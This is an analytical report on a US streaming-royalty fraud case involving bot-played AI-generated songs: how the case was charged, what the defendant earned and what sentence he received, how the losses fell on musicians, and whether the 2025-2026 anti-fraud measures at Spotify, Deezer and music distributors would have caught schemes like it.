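On 19 March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty before Judge John G. Koeltl to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice. Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026) gives the maximum sentence for that count as five years, which suggests that the plea deal changed the charge. The indictment charged conspiracy under a statute that sets the same 20-year maximum for conspiring to commit wire fraud as for committing it. The general federal conspiracy statute has a five-year maximum, so prosecutors probably let him plead guilty under that statute instead.

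Koeltl had scheduled the sentencing for 29 July, but it took place on 6 October. He gave Smith 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

Because a conspiracy needs at least two people, Smith's plea confirms that he had an agreement with somebody, but it doesn't establish what the AI company's chief executive or the music promoter knew. Music Business Worldwide reported that the legal status of both was undisclosed.

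### Why the bots were a crime and the songs weren't

To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show that someone knowingly tried to get money or property through a significant deception and used electronic communications across state or national borders to do it. Streaming music from another state's servers meets the communications requirement, so the case depended on proving the deception.

Streaming services pay royalties because people listen to songs. The indictment lists several ways Smith made the services believe that people were listening to his. He registered accounts in false names and accepted terms that banned bots. He also caused the services to report billions of plays as if real users had chosen the songs, and these reports determined his royalties. When companies asked whether he was faking plays, he denied it.

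Breaking a service's terms isn't enough for fraud. A fan who leaves an album playing on mute overnight may break the same rule, but nobody would call that a federal crime. Smith's concealment makes it much harder to argue that he merely misunderstood a contract. According to the US Department of Justice, he used virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from, to hide that the accounts all operated from his home. He also told his associates to make the accounts and software undetectable.

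There is nothing wrong in principle with uploading AI-generated music, as heise online notes. If Smith had uploaded 200,000 AI songs and waited for listeners, his earnings would have been legal but very small. He committed fraud by using bots to play the songs, and it would have been the same fraud if human musicians had made them.

Invented artist names aren't necessarily fraudulent either. In 2022 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter linked more than 800 fake artist names to the label Firefly Entertainment, as Music Business Worldwide reported, and many of these artists were on Spotify's official playlists. When a real person plays a song by a made-up artist, the play is still genuine, though the listener might feel cheated to learn that the artist was invented.

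Smith's representatives lied specifically about AI once, when they assured the MLC that his songs were human-authored. If Smith had used that lie to collect songwriting royalties on plays by real people, prosecutors might have had a separate fraud case. But the two fraud counts describe a scheme to "artificially inflate streaming data." They don't mention AI themselves, though they incorporate earlier paragraphs that do.

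Prosecutors also charged Smith with money laundering, saying he had used royalties from the fraud to buy more of the bot accounts that generated them. Because of his plea deal, he did not go to trial on that charge.

### Eight million dollars or ten

Sources give three different figures for Smith's earnings. He boasted of $12 million in February 2024, prosecutors alleged more than $10 million in September 2024, and he forfeited about $8.1 million in 2026. Reporters have continued to use the 2024 allegation. *AI Music Fraudster Forced To Face The Music With 18-Month Sentence* (Leong, 2026) still gave a figure of over $10 million the day after the sentencing.

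The forfeiture amount is the most reliable figure because Smith agreed to it and the judge ordered it. It is given to the cent, so someone presumably calculated it from payment records. An indictment requires much weaker evidence than a conviction, and Smith may have exaggerated in his email or counted royalties that the services had withheld.

The gap between $10 million and $8 million may also have a simpler explanation. In June 2019 Smith told his AI supplier and the promoter that each was getting 10% of the proceeds, which would leave him 80%. If $8,091,843.64 is 80% of the total, then:

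$8,091,843.64 ÷ 0.8 = $10,114,804.55

That matches the "more than $10 million" prosecutors originally alleged, but the match could easily be a coincidence, because the partners' shares may have changed over the years and a court can order someone to forfeit money they have already passed on.

The choice of loss figure probably affected the length of the sentence Smith faced. Federal judges start from guidelines that recommend a range based on the facts of a crime, including the size of the loss. Complex reported in March that the expected range was 46 to 57 months. Under the guidelines then in force, a loss above $9.5 million would have counted as two levels more serious than a loss of $8.1 million. With everything else unchanged, the range would have been 57 to 71 months, with a minimum almost a year longer.

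### What each side asked for

Prosecutors wanted at least 46 months, the bottom of the expected range. They emphasised how long the scheme had lasted and how often Smith had lied about it. Prosecutor Nicholas Chiuchiolo told the judge that Smith "knew from the very beginning that what he was doing was wrong", Cooke reports.

The emails support Chiuchiolo. Smith was asking for accounts in made-up names by May 2017, long before the first warning from a distributor. Each company that later confronted him was in effect telling him that it considered the plays fraudulent, so he had several chances to stop.

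Smith's lawyers asked for no prison time. In a letter to the court, which Novaknown quotes, they compared the losses to "a drop in an ocean" and denied that the scheme had seriously hurt any single musician's income. They wrote that people throughout the business, including major labels and publishers, use artificial streaming, and that the judge shouldn't punish one man for the "ills of an industry". They argued that the enormous media attention was already a deterrent.

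### How much each artist lost

The defence's claim about harm can be roughly tested. In July 2024 Beatdapp estimated that fraud takes around $2 billion a year out of artists' royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide. It also estimates that about 10% of streaming is fraudulent. Together, these estimates imply royalties of around $20 billion a year, or $140 billion over seven years.

That total is too high for 2017 to 2024, because streaming was a much smaller business at the start. If the average year was only half as large, the total would be $70 billion. Smith's share would then be:

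$8.1 million ÷ $140 billion = 0.006%

$8.1 million ÷ $70 billion = 0.012%

He therefore took between 6 and 12 cents of every $1,000. A musician who earned $30,000 a year from streaming would have lost about $1.70 to $3.50 a year to him. Even if this crude estimate is wrong by a factor of five, the defence was right that the average musician's loss was tiny.

But the average hides how unevenly the losses may have fallen. In April 2023 Smith had 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music family plans and Taylor Swift had 9.3 million. Suppose that Swift received 1% of the real plays in that category. There would then have been 930 million real plays, and Smith's bots would have accounted for 8% of the total:

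80.9 million ÷ (930 million + 80.9 million) = 8.0%

If Swift's share was 2%, Smith's would be about 15%. The real share isn't public, and the calculation only matters if YouTube paid family-plan royalties from a separate pool and paid for all the fake plays. If it did, a musician who should have earned $50 from the pool in April would have lost between $4 and $7.50, a small amount but a noticeable fraction of their income from that source.

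The more basic problem with the defence's argument is that it would excuse almost any theft from a large enough group. Someone who steals $1 from each of eight million people hasn't seriously hurt any of them, but has stolen $8 million. If Smith had taken ten times as much, the average musician would still have lost only $17 to $35 a year.

Novaknown makes a similar objection but overstates it by saying that Smith spread the theft thin so that no single victim would notice. His emails discuss spreading plays across songs so that the services wouldn't notice. The way services divide royalties automatically spread the losses across musicians, and each would have lost just as little if he had put every play on one song.

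The fraud may also do indirect harm. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) quotes David Sandler, who runs content protection at Warner Music Group, as saying that every dollar spent on fighting fraud is a dollar Warner can't spend on discovering new artists. This is somewhat plausible, although Warner might not spend the savings on unknown musicians. Smith is also responsible for only a small part of the cost, since Warner would have to fight fraud even without him.

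### Whether others do it, and what deters them

Beatdapp's estimate helps the defence show that artificial streaming is widespread. Smith's $8.1 million comes to less than $1.2 million a year, about 0.06% of the $2 billion that Beatdapp thinks fraud takes annually. Beatdapp sells fraud detection, so it benefits if people think the problem is large, but Smith's share would be small even if the true total were a tenth of its estimate.

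The accusation against major labels and publishers is harder to judge. Smith's representatives had made a related argument to the MLC in 2023, pointing out that his promoters also worked for the majors. A label might hire a promoter who secretly uses bots to make a new single look popular. That would also divert royalties, but it wouldn't make Smith's own conduct any less deliberate.

The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group whose members include streaming services and distributors, drew the opposite conclusion from how common the practice is. Cooke reports that the group argued in its court submission that people are more likely to fake plays because of a "perceived lack of a legal risk". It wanted Smith to go to prison so that others would take the risk seriously.

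The alliance has the better argument about publicity, because media attention deters people only if the story ends badly for the criminal. If Smith had received probation, would-be fraudsters would have read that he faked billions of plays over seven years, had to give back the money and avoided prison. The defence was asking the judge to rely on publicity as a deterrent without a prison sentence, the part of the story most likely to frighten anyone.

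Still, a longer sentence might not have deterred many more people. Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the punishment, and that chance looks very low in streaming fraud. It would take about 1,700 fraudsters, each making as much per year as Smith did, to steal $2 billion, and American prosecutors have convicted one. Many of the others are presumably abroad or much smaller, but a second and third conviction would probably change the perceived risk more than keeping Smith in prison for another 28 months.

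The music industry can also create that risk. CMU, the trade publication Cooke writes for, points out that the industry has brought civil cases against companies that sell fake plays. CMU adds that streaming services should, in theory, find Smith's kind of fraud the easiest to spot, because little-known songs by artists who don't exist anywhere else suddenly get large numbers of plays.

### The judge's answer

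Koeltl rejected the claim that nobody had really suffered. "The victims are the artists," he said, according to Novaknown. He called the fraud "extremely serious" and, like the prosecutors, focused on how long it had lasted.

Smith cried as he apologised and said he would accept whatever punishment the court imposed. The sentence was less than half what prosecutors had asked for. Koeltl's reported remarks explain why Smith had to go to prison, but not why his sentence was so far below the recommended minimum. The guilty plea is probably not the main reason, since the guidelines range normally already reflects a plea. Many federal judges think the guidelines give too much weight to the amount of money in fraud cases, and Koeltl may have agreed.

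Smith's 18-month sentence doesn't look unusually light beside those in the MediaMuv case. Jose Teran and Webster Batista Fernandez received 70 and 46 months for a fraud that brought in $23.4 million, or 3.0 and 2.0 months per million dollars, compared with 2.2 for Smith. This comparison is rough because sentences don't normally rise in proportion to the money.

### The Danish case

In March 2024, six months before Smith's arrest, a Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months for using bots to play 689 tracks, Music Business Worldwide reports. The court convicted him of data fraud and copyright infringement. Stereogum nonetheless calls Smith's case the first criminal streaming fraud case in history. Before the Danish case, according to CMU (2024), successful prosecutions for streaming fraud had generally involved people reselling pay television, which is a different crime.

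The defendant, a Danish music executive with a long career, was a music industry insider like Smith. The Danish media withheld his name while he appealed. The higher court raised his sentence to two years, according to heise online. That was longer than Smith's sentence, although the executive had used only a tiny fraction as many songs.

The Danish case doesn't seem to have involved AI. The copyright conviction suggests that at least some of the tracks used other people's music, which gave prosecutors a second offence to charge. Smith avoided that problem by buying songs outright from his supplier.

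With only 689 tracks, though, the Danish executive would have struggled to hide plays on Smith's scale. Smith's 2017 estimate of 661,440 plays a day would have come to 960 per track.

### From "AI-assisted" to "super intelligence"

When Smith pleaded guilty in March, prosecutors called the crime an "AI-assisted fraud", in a statement that Complex quotes. By October the same office was calling it "super intelligence-assisted". The US Department of Justice used the new phrase in the headline of its announcement and described the case as its first criminal charge of this kind. News reports mostly used "AI" instead. Cowen, for instance, wrote that Smith had exploited AI tech.

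Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly surpasses human abilities. The term has no legal significance in Smith's case, but calling his conviction the first for fraud with "super intelligence" makes it sound less important than it was. Cooke describes it as the first conviction of any streaming fraudster in the United States.

### Whether the musicians will get anything back

The October reports mention neither an appeal nor a date for Smith to begin his sentence. An appeal seems unlikely. Defendants normally have 14 days to file one, and plea agreements in the district usually prevent them from challenging a sentence at or below the expected range.

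The reports don't mention any payments to musicians either. Forfeited money goes to the government, unlike restitution, which goes to the victims. The Justice Department can pass forfeited money on to victims, but it has to collect it first. Smith said he hoped to repay the $8 million by working in audio production after prison. Unless he still has much of the money, that isn't realistic, because even at $80,000 a year it would take him a century. He spent at least $1.3 million of the royalties on debit cards for the bot accounts.

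Dividing the money fairly would be difficult too. The MediaMuv victims could point to particular songs that the company had falsely claimed, and hundreds of them came forward. Smith's victims include everyone whose music shared a royalty pool with his, and working out what each of them lost would mean recalculating years of monthly payments without his plays. The musician earning $30,000 a year would turn out to have lost between $12 and $24 over the entire seven years. It would be cheaper to give the recovered money to the services and the MLC to add to their current pools. Some of it would go to people who weren't making music when Smith was running his bots, but most would at least reach working musicians instead of paying for the calculation.

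## What streaming services and distributors check, 2025 to December 2026

Musicians will probably never recover most of the money Smith took, so it is important that streaming services and distributors can stop the next fraud early. These companies have added many checks since 2025, after Smith's scheme had ended. Some would have helped Campbell, but they mostly came too late for her or depended on her noticing the problem herself.

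### Spotify's spam filter and impersonation policy

In September 2025 Spotify announced that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months. That is about 205,000 a day, more than all the tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, a smaller French rival, so Spotify either gets far more uploads or was clearing a backlog. Spotify's examples of spam include duplicates and artificially short tracks, which people can easily make without AI, so not all of the removed tracks were AI music.

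Spotify also announced a filter that tags uploaders who use such tactics and stops recommending their tracks. It introduced the filter cautiously to avoid penalising the wrong people. According to Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, Spotify had removed 50 million such tracks from its recommendations by October 2026 but hadn't necessarily deleted them.

This would have made little difference to Smith. A spammer who relies on real listeners needs recommendations, but Smith's bots played his songs whether or not Spotify recommended them. The filter would have cost him money only if Spotify had also deleted the songs or stopped paying for the plays. It might have drawn attention to him, though, since few honest musicians release thousands of songs a week.

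The impersonation policy from the same announcement allows imitations of an artist's voice only with the artist's permission. Spotify also promised to do more about people who deliver music to someone else's profile, whether or not they made it with AI. That promise fits Campbell's case better because it applies whether or not the covers sounded like her. But the covers still reached her page, and she found them about four months after the announcement.

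The policy relies heavily on complaints, and there are many. By October 2026 Sony Music had asked platforms to remove more than 260,000 AI deepfakes, nearly double the number it had disclosed in March, according to Technopolis News' *Spotify abre a todos os artistas sua ferramenta contra deepfakes* (2026).

### Letting artists approve releases

Spotify began testing Artist Profile Protection in March 2026, two months after Campbell's discovery, and opened it to everyone in November. Artists have to turn it on. A release goes live unless the artist objects under the default setting, Review, but can't list the artist without approval under the stricter setting, Block. Artists who use Block can give trusted distributors a code that marks a release as genuine, so they don't have to approve every song by hand. DistroKid, for example, lets musicians enter the code when they upload.

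According to Spotify, an early version of the test left the artist's name off a release that needed approval if the artist did nothing. The company later reversed this default, apparently to avoid delaying genuine releases. Houghton calls the result a practical fix.

The new default suits busy musicians, who wouldn't want a missed notification to delay a single. But artists who haven't released anything for ten years would lose nothing by blocking every release. Spotify recommended the early version to people who weren't actively releasing music, among others, though those people are among the least likely to log in and turn it on.

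Either setting could have kept the covers off Campbell's main Spotify page. With Review, she would have had to respond to a notification instead of discovering the songs herself. But when an artist declines a release, Spotify removes the artist's name and doesn't necessarily delete the music, so the covers could still have ended up on a second page for another "Murphy Campbell", as at least one did. During the test, the tool also didn't work with every distributor. It wouldn't have affected the copies on Apple Music and YouTube Music, and Spotify says no other service offers artists this much control.

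### The 1,000-play minimum

Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays a year, in force since April 2024, came too late to affect most of Smith's scheme, but his 2017 estimate of 661,440 plays a day shows how it would have worked. Suppose he had spread those plays evenly over 100,000 tracks and four services:

661,440 × 365 = 241,425,600 plays a year

241,425,600 ÷ 4 = 60,356,400 plays on each service

60,356,400 ÷ 100,000 = about 604 plays per track on each service

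No track would reach 1,000 plays on Spotify, so he would get nothing from its pool of recording royalties. He would still get songwriting royalties, which make up about a fifth of what Spotify pays out.

To get paid for the recordings too, he would have to use fewer tracks. With 60,000, each would get just over 1,000 plays a year. That is 2.8 a day instead of 1.7, an increase a service would hardly notice.

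The timing rule is a bigger obstacle because a track earns nothing for plays in the months before it qualifies, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*. At 2.8 plays a day, a new track would take almost a year to qualify. If Smith wanted each track to qualify within 30 days, he could play only about 5,000 tracks at a time, each 33 times a day. That rate is easier to notice, although plenty of real musicians get 33 plays a day.

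The minimum would barely have limited Smith at the scale he eventually reached. His bots generated 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music in April 2023. At that rate, they would generate 971 million plays in a year, enough for 971,000 tracks to qualify on Spotify.

Spotify also requires a minimum number of different listeners but doesn't disclose the number. A paper by German independent labels, published by miz, puts it at 50. If that is right, someone with 20 bot accounts couldn't earn recording royalties without real listeners. But Smith had 1,040 accounts in 2017, or 260 per service if he divided them equally, so he could have met the requirement easily.

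The minimum also takes money from honest musicians. Tracks below it account for about 0.5% of plays, according to Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties*. Their royalties now go to more popular tracks, and Spotify keeps none of the money. Critics quoted in RouteNote's *Why Spotify says its 1,000-stream rule is fairer than it looks* object that every play should count, especially in niche genres with small but devoted audiences.

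Spotify replies that the few cents these tracks earn often never reach the musician, because distributors set minimum withdrawals of $2 to $50 and banks charge fees. This is a good argument about a musician with one unpopular song, but a weaker one about a musician with many. Suppose a folk singer's 40 ballads each get 900 plays a year. At 0.3 cents a play, the 36,000 plays would be worth $108, which is enough to withdraw, but she gets none of it, while a singer with the same number of plays on one song gets the full amount.

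### Deezer's AI detector

Deezer has gone further than Spotify in identifying AI music. Since early 2025 it has run a detector on the music it receives, and in June 2025 it began labelling albums that contain AI tracks. It excludes tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated from its recommendations and editorial playlists. By August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks, according to Wendel (2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

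The number of AI uploads has risen quickly. WIPO gives Deezer's figures for April 2025. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* gives the figures for January 2026, and the law firm Venable (2026) cites matching ones for April. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of all deliveries | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
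| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

AI tracks have mostly added to other music instead of replacing it. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 of them a day, more than half of all deliveries on its busiest days.

Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on plays it identifies as fake.

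The 85% figure can give the impression that streaming fraud is mainly an AI problem. But Music In Africa also reports that 8% of all plays on Deezer were fraudulent, and most of these can't have been plays of AI tracks:

1% × 85% = 0.85% of all plays

3% × 85% = 2.55% of all plays

AI tracks therefore accounted for between about a tenth and a third of the fake plays. The true share could be higher if the detector misses a lot of AI music. But by Deezer's figures, a service that deleted every AI track it identified would still have at least two-thirds of its fake plays.

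Deezer's detector might not have recognised Smith's songs. Deezer says it works on the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio, and that it can add others if it has examples of their output. Smith's supplier used its own software, years earlier. The detector would have been more likely to recognise the covers of Campbell's songs than Smith's songs if whoever made them used Suno. Deezer would then have labelled the covers and stopped recommending them, but a fan who searched for Campbell's name could still have played them.

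In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete some AI tracks. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that the policy covers fully AI-generated tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for at least six months. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, also describes the policy. In October Deezer still called removal a potential future action, so it is unclear how many tracks it has deleted.

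Deletion makes detector errors more harmful. In a test by Liu and colleagues, Deezer's detector wrongly flagged about 6% of unfamiliar human music. At that rate, it would mislabel 5,700 of the 95,000 other tracks Deezer receives each day. The test used old recordings, so the rate on new releases may be much lower, but even one error in a thousand would mean almost 35,000 mislabelled tracks a year. A mislabelled song gets no recommendations, which makes it less likely that anyone will play it within six months. An unknown musician's song could therefore be deleted because of a detector error.

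### Fingerprint screening before release

On 2 April 2026 TikTok's distributor SoundOn announced that it would screen uploads with Derivative Works Detection, a new tool from the audio-recognition company ACRCloud. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok’s distro service SoundOn cracks down on manipulated audio via ACRCloud partnership* explains that the tool uses audio fingerprints to find copyrighted recordings, even if someone has changed their speed or pitch. SoundOn runs the check before the music reaches streaming services.

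The Philadelphia folk duo Makeshift Hammer had the problem this tool is meant to solve. Around 2024, a fan told them about *Blue Road*, an album by an unknown artist called Carey Dupont. It consisted of the duo's own recordings, slightly sped up or slowed down and retitled. "Banker and a Liar", for example, became "Bankers and Liars". In *AI Bots Stole My Music*, band member Lyman-Schmidt (2026) writes that the album was on every streaming service.

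The tool probably wouldn't have caught the covers of Campbell's songs if a generator had made all the audio from scratch. SoundOn also distributed the fake Blaze Foley song, and fingerprinting wouldn't have exposed it either if the song was new.

Fingerprints could have helped more with the false claims on Campbell's videos, if LaManna is right that someone registered Campbell's own recordings. But Vydia would have needed a database that contained her music. Comparing dates might have worked better, since her videos were already on YouTube when "Murphy Rider" submitted the files. That check would also flag honest labels that register old recordings late, so someone would have to review the results.

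### Identity checks and charges for distributors

NPR's report on fake songs, republished by Michigan Public, found that distributors often pass music on without any authentication. Music Business Worldwide quotes Campbell as saying she had thought there were "a little bit more checks in place".

An ID check might have deterred both the person who released the covers and "Murphy Rider", because Campbell could have tried to get their real names and sue them. The checks that IFPI wants on subscribers would have been a greater threat to Smith, but services would also have to run them on hundreds of millions of honest listeners.

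Spotify has instead given distributors a financial reason to be careful. Under a policy it announced in November 2023, it charges labels and distributors for each track with "flagrant artificial streaming", according to RouteNote's *Spotify confirm changes to streaming royalties*. Spotify argued that the industry should discourage fraudsters from uploading, because catching fake plays afterwards wasn't enough.

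The charge could have shortened Smith's scheme by giving his first distributor a strong reason to drop him sooner. At $10 a track, for example, the distributor would have owed $100,000 if Spotify had caught fake plays on 10,000 of his songs. But Spotify would have had to detect the plays first, and Smith was spreading them out to prevent that.

Honest musicians could be penalized for bots they never knowingly hired, because a streaming service can see that plays are fake but not who paid for them. According to WIPO, companies that sell fake plays present them as a legitimate way for musicians to grow, so a musician can buy what looks like advertising and get bots. A rival or a stranger could also direct bots at someone's song.

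A distributor then has to decide whether to believe the musician, which is difficult. In 2019 Smith blamed the promotion companies he had hired, which is also what an innocent musician would say. If the song earns $3 a year and the charge is $10, the distributor loses money even if it keeps all the earnings. Investigating properly would cost far more, so the cheapest response is to pass the charge on to the musician or remove the song. Stricter penalties would make innocent musicians more likely to have their music removed unless they also had a good way to appeal.

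### Labels on AI music

Spotify relies mainly on musicians to say how they used AI. In April 2026 it began showing credits for AI vocals, lyrics or production when an artist discloses them through a label or distributor. By August artists were submitting tens of thousands of these credits a day. But not every distributor supports the credits, and Spotify warns that a song without one may still contain AI.

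Voluntary credits are useful for honest musicians but don't stop dishonest ones. Smith wouldn't have disclosed that he used AI, and neither would someone who releases songs under Campbell's name and wants people to think they are hers.

In mid-September Spotify added an "AI Persona" badge for profiles whose artist appears to be an AI-generated person. Spotify's reviewers can apply the badge even without a disclosure, and the artist can appeal. By default, Spotify doesn't recommend music from these profiles.

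The badge depends on who the artist appears to be, not how they made the music. Campbell is a real person, so a fake song on her page wouldn't get one. Her page could also qualify for another badge, Verified by Spotify, which tells listeners that the artist is human. That might make a fake song there more convincing. The Verified badge would help if the fake were on a second Murphy Campbell page, because only the real singer's page would have it.

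*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries wanted services to label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of 57% of its new subscribers. These are different groups, so the numbers don't show exactly how many were wrong. Still, many people evidently can't tell when music is AI-generated, and in Deezer's 2025 survey 97% failed to identify which of three songs were AI.

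Deezer has promised to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI music from search results. This would be more useful to a fan looking for Campbell than a badge that relies on disclosure, if the detector recognised the covers.

### Would the checks have worked?

The table gives a rough judgement of each measure, assuming it had been in place at the time.

| Measure | Smith's fake plays | Fake covers under Campbell's name | False claims on her videos |
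|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify's spam filter | Perhaps, if it led to removal | Unlikely | No |
| Artist approval | No | Yes, on her main Spotify page | No |
| 1,000-play minimum | Slightly less profitable | No | No |
| Deezer's AI detector | Perhaps | Might label them | No |
| Fingerprint screening | No | Unlikely | Only if the database had her recordings |
| ID checks on uploaders | No | Might deter the uploader | Might deter the claimant |
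| Charges for distributors | Might end the scheme sooner | No | No |
| Voluntary AI credits | No | No | No |

Only ID checks might have helped with both of Campbell's problems, and they work without anyone having to determine whether a song is AI. The most direct measure against fraud like Smith's is to detect fake plays and refuse to pay for them, which services were already trying to do in 2018.

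### Why the companies don't check more

When NPR asked about a fake song released under the name of the band Here We Go Magic, Spotify said that bad actors exploit gaps in a "complex supply chain". The streaming service Tidal said that all platforms were getting an influx of AI tracks through outside distributors. Charley Kiefer, who works in distribution for the band's label, thought both distributors and services had to fix the problem. LaManna defended Vydia's record and said the company prided itself on "doing this the right way".

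Kiefer is right that both have a role, but their incentives differ. A distributor that charges a commission earns money on fake plays until someone detects them. One that charges a flat fee wants as many customers as possible, and may lose some to a competitor each time it requests a document. Even a conscientious distributor can't do much about a fraudster who moves to a less careful one, as Smith did after his first distributor confronted him.

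Streaming services lose little of their own money to fake plays. But fake songs annoy subscribers, and storing millions of tracks that nobody plays costs money. Deezer also has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem, because it sells its detector to other companies. Its figures are still more informative than Spotify's total of 75 million spam tracks, which doesn't show how many were AI-generated or how many of their plays were fake.

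Streaming services have power over distributors, because a distributor that can't deliver to Spotify would quickly lose customers. The services could require every distributor to verify new uploaders, which would remove the advantage of being lax. But this would also make it harder for a teenager without an ID to release a first song, and musicians might have to send their passports to companies that don't protect personal data well. Deezer has mentioned a change to its supplier policy as a possible next step, but says it needs careful consideration.
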